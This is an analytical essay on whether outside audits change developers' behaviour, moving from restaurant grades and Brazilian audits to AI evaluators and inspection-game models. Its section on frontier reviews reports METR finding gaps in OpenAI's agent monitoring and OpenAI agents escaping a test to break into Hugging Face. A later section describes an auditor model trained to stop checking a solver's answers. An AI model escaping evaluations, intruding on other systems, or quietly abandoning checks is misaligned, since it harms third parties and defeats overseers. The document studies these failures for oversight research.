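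Neighboring Orange County introduced no grades, but its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as though they had introduced grades in 1998, they found much the same "effect". When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

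Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but said it was still pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the new rule might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect, even with Jin and Leslie's preferred comparison group.

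Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger, because spillovers from a rule that began in 1998 can't explain why salmonella had been falling since the mid-1990s. But their side acknowledges that it never re-examined the scores or the revenue. Diners probably did react to the cards, and restaurants probably did try to get better grades. It is much less certain that the kitchens became cleaner, because the hospital admissions were the main evidence that the higher scores reflected real improvements.

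### Audits of local governments in Brazil

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors couldn't remove or imprison a mayor, but voters could remove one and courts could do both, so this case is the closest match to an auditor who only reports.

Brazil's audit lottery led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from the Brazilian institute IDP. The lottery drew some municipalities more than once, so researchers could use a later audit to check whether the earlier one had made a difference. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%.

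Avis and colleagues estimated a model of politicians' behavior to separate the influence of voters from that of courts. They attributed most of the reduction to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, which fits with the rise in legal action. This split depends on the model, because the lottery alone couldn't separate the two influences.

The audits had less effect on the officials who work under the mayors. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim report that the same audits removed corrupt politicians from office, but the only short-run improvement they found in the bureaucracy was in managerial practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. They found the limited improvement surprising because Brazilian law also threatens corrupt bureaucrats with severe punishment.

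Weak or dishonest auditing probably does not explain the modest results. The government recruits the auditors on merit and sends them for only two weeks, partly so they have little time to grow close to the people they audit. Earlier research found no sign that they manipulated their reports.

### Which of these cases resemble AI developers?

The four cases measure different things, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable.

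| Case | Who could react, and how strongly | Who could see the finding | How easily people could switch | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat inspections | The regulator, but severely only against extreme polluters | The plant and the regulator; the experiment added no publicity | Neighbours would have to move | Compliance rose slightly |
| US safety press releases | Workers, mainly where unions were strong | Readers of local papers and trade magazines | Workers could change jobs, at a cost | Violations at nearby workplaces fell by 73% |
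| Los Angeles grade cards | Diners; an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B | Anyone at the door | Very easily | Scores rose by 5.3%, with no good evidence of less illness |
| Brazilian audits | Voters and courts; legal action became 20% more likely | Voters and legal authorities | Residents would have to move, but could vote | Corruption fell by 8% |

Easy switching doesn't seem to be necessary for a response. Workers can't change jobs as easily as diners change restaurants, and few Brazilians will move because of an audit, but employers and mayors responded anyway. In both cases, people with a reason to care could punish the employer or mayor without leaving. In Gujarat, the regulator had ample power but mostly didn't use it against ordinary violators.

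Findings probably have more effect when they are easy to see, and more still when people can understand them at a glance. Dai and Luca (2020), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, tested this with restaurant hygiene scores posted online. Consumers responded when the scores appeared, and responded more when a prominent alert drew attention to them. AI evaluators publish their findings in long technical reports and have no common scale like a hygiene score, so customers can't easily tell whether one developer's model is worse than another's.

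Restaurant grades are a poor guide to how customers would respond to most of the risks people fear from AI. A diner who avoids a restaurant graded C protects her own health and can eat next door for about the same price. A developer's business customers would pay far more to switch, often over a flaw that mainly endangers other people.

The evidence from the press releases applies better to a developer's staff, whose scarce skills give them bargaining power even without a union. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson mentioned workers at Google and Starbucks who use social media to publicise their employers' bad practices. But an AI engineer who spoke up would more often be protecting strangers, unlike the poultry plant workers, who were protecting their own health.

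The figure of 210 inspections may not carry over to AI developers. OSHA succeeded partly by reaching many workplaces it would otherwise rarely visit. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they covered. A report about one frontier developer can alarm only a few others. They may react strongly, since they probably follow each other's troubles closely, but an auditor could also visit them all.

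Brazil shows that an auditor without powers can still have an effect when courts are willing to act. This is hard to apply to AI because stealing federal money is plainly a crime, while releasing a model after two days of testing may break no law, so a prosecutor who reads a damning audit may have no offence to charge. Where a statute does require particular precautions, the Brazilian result is encouraging, though the 8% reduction is modest.

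The restaurants, factories and mayors in these studies could not choose or refuse their inspectors, whereas AI companies mostly can. The studies therefore measured effects under conditions more favorable to auditors in at least that respect.

It would also be hard to tell whether audits of AI developers had prevented any harm. When Ho's team planned its Seattle trial, it realised that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a true 20% reduction would be difficult to detect. Los Angeles County, with millions of residents, averaged 213 salmonella admissions a year. Catastrophic AI accidents are much rarer, and there are too few developers to form a large comparison group. Researchers will have to look for effects on more frequent events, such as delayed releases, repaired safeguards and changes to a company's testing.

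## Have outside findings changed what AI developers do?

The best-documented case of AI companies improving a product after outside criticism is eight years old and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three of these products, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Buolamwini and Gebru had no power over the companies and no inside access. They used the same services that app developers use, and tested them on photographs of parliamentarians, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and of darker and lighter faces. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

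### Companies the audit named and companies it didn't

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see what the companies had done. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades hadn't covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates for any group.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
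|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 |

The named companies' error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, however, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

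Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect guide to how the other three companies would have done without the audit, because nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the original three for their large market shares and influence. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was selling its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the audit had affected Kairos too.

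The missing 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos are a bigger problem, because without them we can't tell whether the two companies had improved a lot from a worse start by 2018 or hadn't improved at all. Both had lower overall error rates in 2018 than IBM and Megvii had in 2017, as we would expect if the whole industry was getting better.

The audit probably did cause much of the improvement, though. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions. The auditors sent all three companies the results privately on December 19, 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about six months, one day apart. IBM was so quick that it may have started work before it heard from the auditors. The gains were concentrated among darker-skinned women, but this is weaker evidence of the audit's effect than it looks, because the products already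 got nearly every lighter-skinned man right and had little room to improve there.

Either fear or new information could explain why the companies acted. In some standard collections of test photographs, up to 95% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a company that relied on these collections could easily have missed the problem. But the auditors also named several competitors at once, and Raji and Buolamwini think this put pressure on each company to keep up with the others.

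Either motive could have been enough, because the companies gave up little by fixing the flaw. They seem to have relied mainly on more varied training data, and their products became more accurate overall. In the terms used earlier, B, the gain from leaving the flaw alone, was close to zero once the companies knew about it, so even a small L would do. The case therefore doesn't show whether a developer would respond to a report by giving up something valuable, such as a month's lead over a rival.

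IBM also published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the photographs on which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%, so anyone relying on IBM's announcement would have greatly underestimated the problem.

A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Reducing errors on the task that the auditors had tested did not guarantee similar improvements on related tasks. But according to Raji and colleagues, NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular tests before Gender Shades, so the audit may have changed what the government looked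 for.

The companies made their largest concessions in June 2020. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped police from using its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. By then the audit was more than two years old, and protests about race and policing had just swept the United States. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades in letters to companies and officials, so it may have influenced what the companies conceded, but the protests explain the timing much better.

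Companies can also use outside tests to their advantage. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it collected its photographs.

### Three editions of a transparency ranking

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as where their training data came from and whether outsiders tested a model for risks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times. The figures below come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

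| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Every company submitted a report |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six |

A company already knows what data it used, so it learns nothing about its own model from a low score. If the Index changes a company's behaviour, it is because somebody asked for the information or because the company cares how it looks.

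In 2024, asking companies for information led them to disclose more. Every company that had also been in the first edition made new information public, and across all the companies the new disclosures covered an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Some of this information was easy to give, such as several companies' explanations that they didn't use human workers to create training data. But several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

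Much of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 comes from changes in who and what the researchers scored. They added four companies, which averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, only five or six points lower than the year before. The researchers also changed all but nine of the 100 questions, making several of them stricter.

Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18 and earned no points for information about how it built its model. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

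Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. Reports that companies prepared themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because companies can disclose information that researchers couldn't find by searching. So a company that stops cooperating is likely to lose points even if it is no more secretive than before.

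Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked fourth to eighth. They suggest that large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, L is above zero but small. The five companies may also disclose similar things because they have similar products and get similar legal advice.

Customers seem to influence developers more than embarrassment does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice as many points as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to protect itself by asking questions. IBM uses its openness as a selling point.

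Fear of lawsuits can also make companies disclose less. Copyright holders have sued several developers, which gives the others a reason not to reveal what they trained on. Companies also have less reason to publish risks than capabilities, because good test scores attract customers and an admitted risk might help someone sue. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out.

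The researchers credit the Index with some new disclosures in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they prevent theft of their models. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the US government they would protect their models had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two groups overlap only partly, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Nobody has tracked a similar set of developers that the Index left out, so we don't know whether the ranking slowed the retreat from openness or made no difference.

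### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which makes bias audits compulsory for employers who use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes, and the employer must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

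In the first six months, employers published only 19 audits under the law, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, decided it was exempt or doesn't use such software. The law also doesn't require employers to do anything about a large disparity that an audit finds.

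An employer therefore has little to gain by publishing. Suppose an audit costs $30,000, including the expected cost of lawsuits in which rejected applicants use the published results. If an employer that skips the audit has a 1 in 50 chance of getting caught, complying saves it money only if the penalty exceeds $1.5 million. These numbers are invented, but the chance of getting caught seems to have been low.

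The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and operators sent only three to the right place, so some people who wanted to complain may not have got through.

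Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because job applicants often don't know that software rejected them, and the employers who most need watching are those who disclose nothing. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including doing more reviews on its own initiative, so compliance may improve.

The law regulates employers rather than the companies that build the software, and its main failure has been in getting audits published at all, so we can't learn from it how developers respond to bad findings. Finding out whether the tools became fairer would require selection rates from before the law or from similar employers in another city, but employers outside New York had no duty to publish theirs.

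### Reviews of frontier developers

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from October 2026, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. It found that when the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

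This may well be partly a direct response. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A company in that position would probably start watching its agents more closely even if METR had not visited, and would also expect regulators and courts to take an interest.

The break-in began in an evaluation, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to monitor evaluations. The reason to monitor training runs is less obvious, but that part of the change matches a gap that METR reported. I therefore think METR is more likely to have influenced the monitoring of training runs than of evaluations, though OpenAI could have found the gap by itself while investigating the break-in.

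If METR did make the difference, learning is a more natural explanation than fear. OpenAI let the reviewers in, and a company that invites people to look for holes in its monitoring presumably wants to fix at least some of them. The new monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own agents, so the company had good reason to pay for it without any outside threat. Fear may still have affected how fast OpenAI moved or how much it promised in public. OpenAI's plans from before the review would help separate these explanations, as would a comparison with a developer that suffered a similar break-in but had no outside reviewers.

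Public criticism without that kind of cooperation has had less visible success. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades the leading companies in its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a C+ in the July 2026 edition, and the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

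These four companies have faced more outside scrutiny than almost any other AI developers, and they still retreated. The grades may have had some effect, since the companies might have retreated further without them. Competition pushed them to retreat, because a commitment to wait or run extra tests is harder to keep when a rival is about to launch. B is also much larger for keeping such a commitment than for retraining a face classifier on better photographs, so the same embarrassment that was enough in 2018 could easily be too little now.

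The public record probably misrepresents how often developers act on outside findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact non-public information from the only outside investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Companies also have much more reason to announce advice they took than advice they rejected. But the record omits some successes too, such as flaws that testers report privately and companies fix before release.

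Evaluators could learn much more by tracking whether companies follow their recommendations. An evaluator could give a third party a dated list of its recommendations before a company responds, then check six months later which ones the company had carried out and at least identify those it had refused.

An evaluator could also run a small experiment. Suppose it makes 60 moderately important recommendations over several reviews. It gives all of them to the companies at once, but publishes a random half immediately and the other half six months later. The companies learn the same amount from both halves, so if they carry out 20 of the published recommendations and 12 of the unpublished ones, the difference is a rough measure of what publicity adds. The companies would have to agree to this, and knowing that the second half would eventually be published would shrink the difference. The experiment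 should leave out any flaw that criminals could exploit in the meantime or that the public urgently needs to know about.

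## Why would the auditor do the costly work of looking?

So far we have assumed that the auditor examines every release. Real auditors decide how hard to look, and their effort, like the developer's care, is hard for outsiders to observe. Two evaluators might publish the same clean report, one after three months of trying to break a model and the other after a weekend of standard tests.

Suppose a foundation pays an auditor $3 million per report, and a thorough examination costs the auditor $2 million. The auditor keeps $1 million if it does the examination and $3 million if it doesn't. Raising the fee doesn't give it more reason to look, because it receives the fee either way. Tirole's supervisor had no reason to lie because his wage was flat, but for the same reason he has no financial incentive to find anything out.

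An auditor that cares about money will therefore look only if it gains something from what it finds. Let v be the value to the auditor, in money, of finding a real problem. This value could come from a bonus, the funding that follows a famous discovery, or how much its staff care about getting a dangerous flaw repaired.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. The developer decides whether to cut corners on a release, and the auditor decides whether to examine it, each without seeing the other's choice. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm (f = 0). Cutting corners saves the developer $40 million (B), and a bad report costs it $150 million (L). An examination costs the auditor $2 million (k) and has a one-in-two chance of catching a careless release (d). Each catch is worth $20 million to the auditor (v).

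An auditor that examined every release would deter the developer from cutting corners, because the developer's expected loss of $75 million would exceed the $40 million it saved. But then the auditor would find nothing, and could save $2 million per release by not looking. If it stopped looking, the developer would cut corners, and each examination would then bring the auditor an average of $10 million. So neither side can settle on always doing the same thing.

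They can settle on a mixture in which each is indifferent between its two choices. If the developer is careless with a share s of its releases, an examination earns the auditor s × d × v on average and costs k. The auditor is indifferent when

s = k / (d × v) = 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 20%

If the auditor examines a share a of releases, carelessness costs the developer a × d × L on average and gains it B. The developer is indifferent when

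a = B / (d × L) = 40 / (0.5 × 150) = 53%

How often the developer is careless doesn't depend on L, its loss from a bad report. If L doubles from $150 million to $300 million, the auditor examines only 27% of releases, and the developer is still careless with 20% of all releases. The larger loss makes carelessness less attractive, so the auditor expects to find less and looks less often, until carelessness is as attractive as before. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "paradox of penalties" and trace it to the political scientist George Tsebelis.

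Doubling L also makes the developer appear to have improved when it hasn't. Out of 100 releases, 20 are careless in both cases, but the auditor reports about five problems when L is $150 million and fewer than three when it is $300 million.

The table changes one value at a time, with money in millions of dollars.

| Change | Careless releases | Releases examined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 53% |
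| L rises from 150 to 300 | 20% | 27% |
| L falls from 150 to 60 | 100% | 100% |
| v rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 53% |
| d rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12.5% | 33% |
| k rises from 2 to 12 | 100% | 0% |

When L is only 60, even constant auditing costs a careless developer just $30 million on average, so it always cuts corners. The auditor then audits often and finds many problems but deters no one. Raising L from 60 to 150 therefore greatly reduces carelessness, but raising it further brings no more improvement. When k is 12, an examination costs the auditor $12 million and would bring in only $10 million even if every release were careless, so the auditor never looks.

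The paradox assumes that v stays the same when L rises. If a finding that does the developer twice as much harm also brings the auditor twice as much funding, v doubles too, and carelessness falls to 10%. The argument also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and that the auditor can quietly vary its effort from one release to the next.

Even then, the two sides may never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who learn from experience can keep cycling through strategies instead. A figure like 20% might then be an average over years of vigilance after a scandal and years of complacency.

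### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people in Leipzig. Everyone first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from another player, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief and earn a reward for catching one. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the rest.

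With these payoffs, the theory predicts that the heavier punishment will cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Inspections fell, but by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The punishment affected theft more than it affected inspection. Rauhut and Junker conclude that heavier punishment deters people partly because they aren't strategic enough to behave as the theory requires.

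Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, adds that people learn slowly in these games. An evaluator and a frontier developer may deal with each other only a few times a year, so they have less practice than the players in Leipzig. They also have to guess each other's payoffs, whereas the experimenters fixed the players' payoffs. But a company with lawyers and strategists might reason more carefully than the players.

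Just as strangely, the theory predicts that raising the auditor's reward, v, should reduce violations without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this on 200 people. Theft fell when inspectors could earn more, as predicted, but inspections also rose. People seem to respond to their own incentives more than the equilibrium predicts, so a heavier outside reaction probably deters some carelessness, and a better-rewarded auditor probably looks more.

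Rewarding good conduct instead of punishing bad conduct can in theory backfire in an inspection game, for example because inspecting becomes more expensive if the inspector has to pay a bonus to everyone it finds behaving well. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, found that fines deterred violations, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicted. In a repeated version of the game, they found that employers could reduce shirking with either sanctions or rewards. But those employers handed out the sanctions and rewards themselves, which a report-only auditor can't do.

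### Promising to look

If the auditor could commit to examining slightly more than 53% of releases, and the developer believed it, the developer would always take care. Carelessness would fall from 20% of releases to zero, with hardly any more auditing than before. Without that commitment, one release in five has to be careless for auditing to be worth the auditor's effort.

Commitment also makes L, the developer's loss from a bad report, useful again. If a bad report costs the developer $300 million, a promise to examine just over 27% of releases is enough to make the developer always take care. Becker's advice to combine heavy punishments with few inspections depends on the auditor's ability to keep such a promise.

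The promise costs the auditor an average of about $1.1 million per release, and the auditor never finds anything. An auditor that works for the thrill or profit of discovery would rather not make the promise. It benefits the people whom careless releases would have harmed, so they, or somebody acting for them, would have to pay for it.

Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1992) studies a principal who does the auditing herself and can't commit to it in advance. Her contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and her a reason to audit, so she has to weigh non-compliance against efficiency. She audits more often than she would if she could commit, so she spends more on audits and still gets less compliance. In the simple game above, the audit rate is almost the same with or without commitment, but Khalil's principal can also change the terms of the contract.

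*The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015), a preliminary paper, shows that the best contract for the principal may charge even an honest agent a penalty equal to the cost of the audit and compensate him through a higher price. She then recovers the cost of each audit, so she has no reason to skip one. Imperfect audits can help in the same way, because false alarms also bring in penalties. For AI, reimbursing an auditor for each examination seems much better than letting it profit from false alarms, which would ruin the value of its reports.

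### Paying somebody else to look

In *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, Strausz (1995) asks whether a principal should monitor an agent herself or hire a supervisor who would use the same methods. He finds that hiring the supervisor is better for two reasons. The principal can adjust the supervisor's incentives separately from the agent's, and she can commit to wages that she couldn't if she did the monitoring herself. This result holds even if the supervisor and the agent can collude.

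For example, a government department that already relies on an AI system may gain nothing by exposing a flaw in it, in which case its v is zero and it never looks. It could offer an outside auditor $20 million for each confirmed problem. In the inspection game, the developer would then be careless with 20% of releases. Offering $40 million would reduce this to 10% without changing the department's average cost of about $1.1 million per release, because the auditor would collect the payment half as often.

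When METR reports to the public, nobody offers to pay it for results in this way. The first of Strausz's advantages therefore disappears, because no one can raise v when carelessness is too common.

Some of the second advantage can survive, since a funder can still pay for work even if it can't pay for findings. It might fund 20 examinations a year for five years. The auditor might announce beforehand which releases it will examine, and later publish how many hours and how much computing it used. Hours are an imperfect measure of effort, though, because staff can spend 400 hours running tests they expect the model to pass. An outside auditor is also less tempted than the department to ignore a flaw in a system the department depends on.

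A funder could check for this by planting flaws. David Rahman's 2012 article *But who will monitor the monitor?*, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, shows that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. In the running example, if one release in five contained a planted flaw and the auditor earned $20 million for each one it caught, the expected reward would cover the cost of looking even if the developer were always careful. With a $100 million reward, one in 25 would be enough. But the developer would probably have to help plant the flaws, and someone would have to reward the auditor for finding them or drop it for missing them.

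### Bounties for catching unsafe companies

Paying an auditor for each confirmed problem may not reward it for looking harder if the payer sees only the number of problems found. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that can see how many offenders a monitor detects, but not how hard the monitor worked or how many people offended. Suppose developers are careless with 50 of 100 releases when an auditor examines 20% of them, but with only 20 when it examines 50%. If the auditor detects half of the careless releases it examines, it catches five either way. A bounty pays the same for both, so the auditor examines 20%, which is less work, and developers are careless with 30 more releases than if it had examined 50%.

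*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem with 50 companies competing to develop a valuable AI system. Skipping safety precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster. The government requires every company to have an auditor. An auditor that invests in good tools detects 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit of money, while an auditor that doesn't invest breaks even and detects none. The government can't tell which auditors have invested.

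Companies, however, see the auditor's choice before they decide how to behave. Over much of the range where society would want them to take precautions, they learn to do so only under a good auditor. The table gives each auditor's profit when companies behave this way and the government pays 1.2 units.

| How the government pays | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
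| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| The same amount to everyone, withdrawn after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

If auditors earn a bounty for catching violations, a good auditor never collects it, because companies behave safely when they expect to be caught. Auditors learn that investing in detection doesn't pay, and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still has no violations to catch. The government can instead pay every auditor and take the money back from those that miss a violation, so good auditors keep their payment.

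This seems to contradict the inspection game, where a larger reward for each catch reduces carelessness. The difference is what the developer can see. A developer can find out whether an evaluator has hired skilled people and bought enough computing power, but not easily whether those people read its incident logs last week. Bounties might therefore encourage a well-equipped auditor to use its equipment without giving anyone a reason to buy it.

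Before the government can withdraw a payment, somebody has to discover the violation that the auditor missed. The table assumes that somebody always does. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a poor auditor would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to be more than ten times the extra cost of being a good auditor. For rare disasters, the government might learn of a miss only when the disaster happened. Bova and his co-authors accept that their scheme needs a government that monitors AI companies itself.

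The scheme also doesn't make every auditor good. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor misses many violations and loses about 0.57 on average, while a poor one breaks even. The auditors in this model are more powerful than most AI evaluators, because a company they catch has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

The revised version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), renames bounties "Adversarial Incentives" and reaches the same conclusions. It also warns that reputation can work like a bounty if auditors win trust and future work mainly by exposing unsafe companies. Such auditors have a reason to exaggerate when companies are behaving well. A funder could do better by reviewing an evaluator's clean reports once more is known about the models, and ending its support if the evaluator missed flaws that a careful examination would have found.

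### A checker that stopped checking

In the programming experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor, a model that tested the solver's answers, almost stopped testing when the rewards stayed fixed. It gained 1 point for catching a faulty solution, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test, but lost nothing for letting a faulty solution pass without trying to test it. A little over halfway through training, it was declining to test 99.7% of the time.

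Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's silence to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too little to gain by testing. This is probably only part of the explanation. On problems held back from training, about 60% of the solver's outputs were still wrong answers at the end, so the auditor had plenty of errors to catch. Staying silent was also the safest policy, because the auditor could lose twice as much from one invalid test as it gained from catching one wrong answer.

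In another version, the auditor earned 1 point for catching a faulty solution and 1 point for testing a sound one without raising a false alarm, and it kept testing. This is similar to paying auditors who correctly find no problems.

But the solver hardly improved in that version either, and 61% of its outputs were still wrong answers. The solver earned nothing for a wrong answer whether or not the auditor caught it, so L was effectively zero. Only the version with changing rewards greatly reduced wrong answers, partly because the solver learned to decline problems it would probably get wrong.

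These results are a warning about institutions. Training made rewarded behaviour more common without either model having to reason about the other, so an auditor's vigilance can evidently disappear without corruption or a deliberate decision to be lazy. But Agarwal and colleagues ran each main version of the experiment only once, with small models, on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Their results don't show how strong the effect would be among people, including how many clean audits in a row would make METR's staff complacent or how far professional pride would prevent it.

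### Auditors with a mission

A nonprofit may not need a bonus, because its staff may care a great deal about finding dangerous flaws. Their concern then acts as v. If they value each discovery at $200 million, they will examine every release once the developer in the inspection game is careless with more than 2% of them.

People sometimes pay to monitor others even when they earn nothing from it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One person could take about €9 that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, knowing that a higher chance cost more and that catching the person earned no reward. Monitors chose a higher chance of detection when someone had deliberately set a higher sanction, whereas the paradox of penalties predicts that higher sanctions lead to less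 monitoring.

When a computer picked the sanction at random, the monitors didn't respond to its size. So they may have been reacting to a sign that another person took the theft seriously, or to their own decision to be strict, more than to the sanction itself. If evaluators behave similarly, visible support from regulators or customers might make them work harder. But every monitor had to pay for at least a 25% chance of detection, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have preferred to do nothing.

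The potential thieves didn't expect better detection when the sanction was higher. Likewise, an evaluator that works unusually hard may deter nobody unless developers know how hard it works.

The motivation that a sense of mission provides can also depend on whether anyone acts on the reports. Suppose a flaw would do $100 million of harm, and the auditor's staff count all of it as their own loss. If one report in five leads to a repair, finding the flaw is worth $20 million to them. If only one in fifty does, finding it is worth $2 million, and a $2 million examination that catches half of all flaws isn't worthwhile even if every release is flawed. Staff who are just as committed as before may stop looking because developers ignore them. If a stronger outside reaction makes repairs more likely, it can raise v along with L, and then it does reduce carelessness.

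Very strong motivation causes different problems. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, if an authority employs a monitor who is strongly motivated to curb crime, it can get only high levels of monitoring, even if it would prefer less. Staff convinced that a model is dangerous may also read ambiguous results as proof, which raises f and therefore weakens deterrence.

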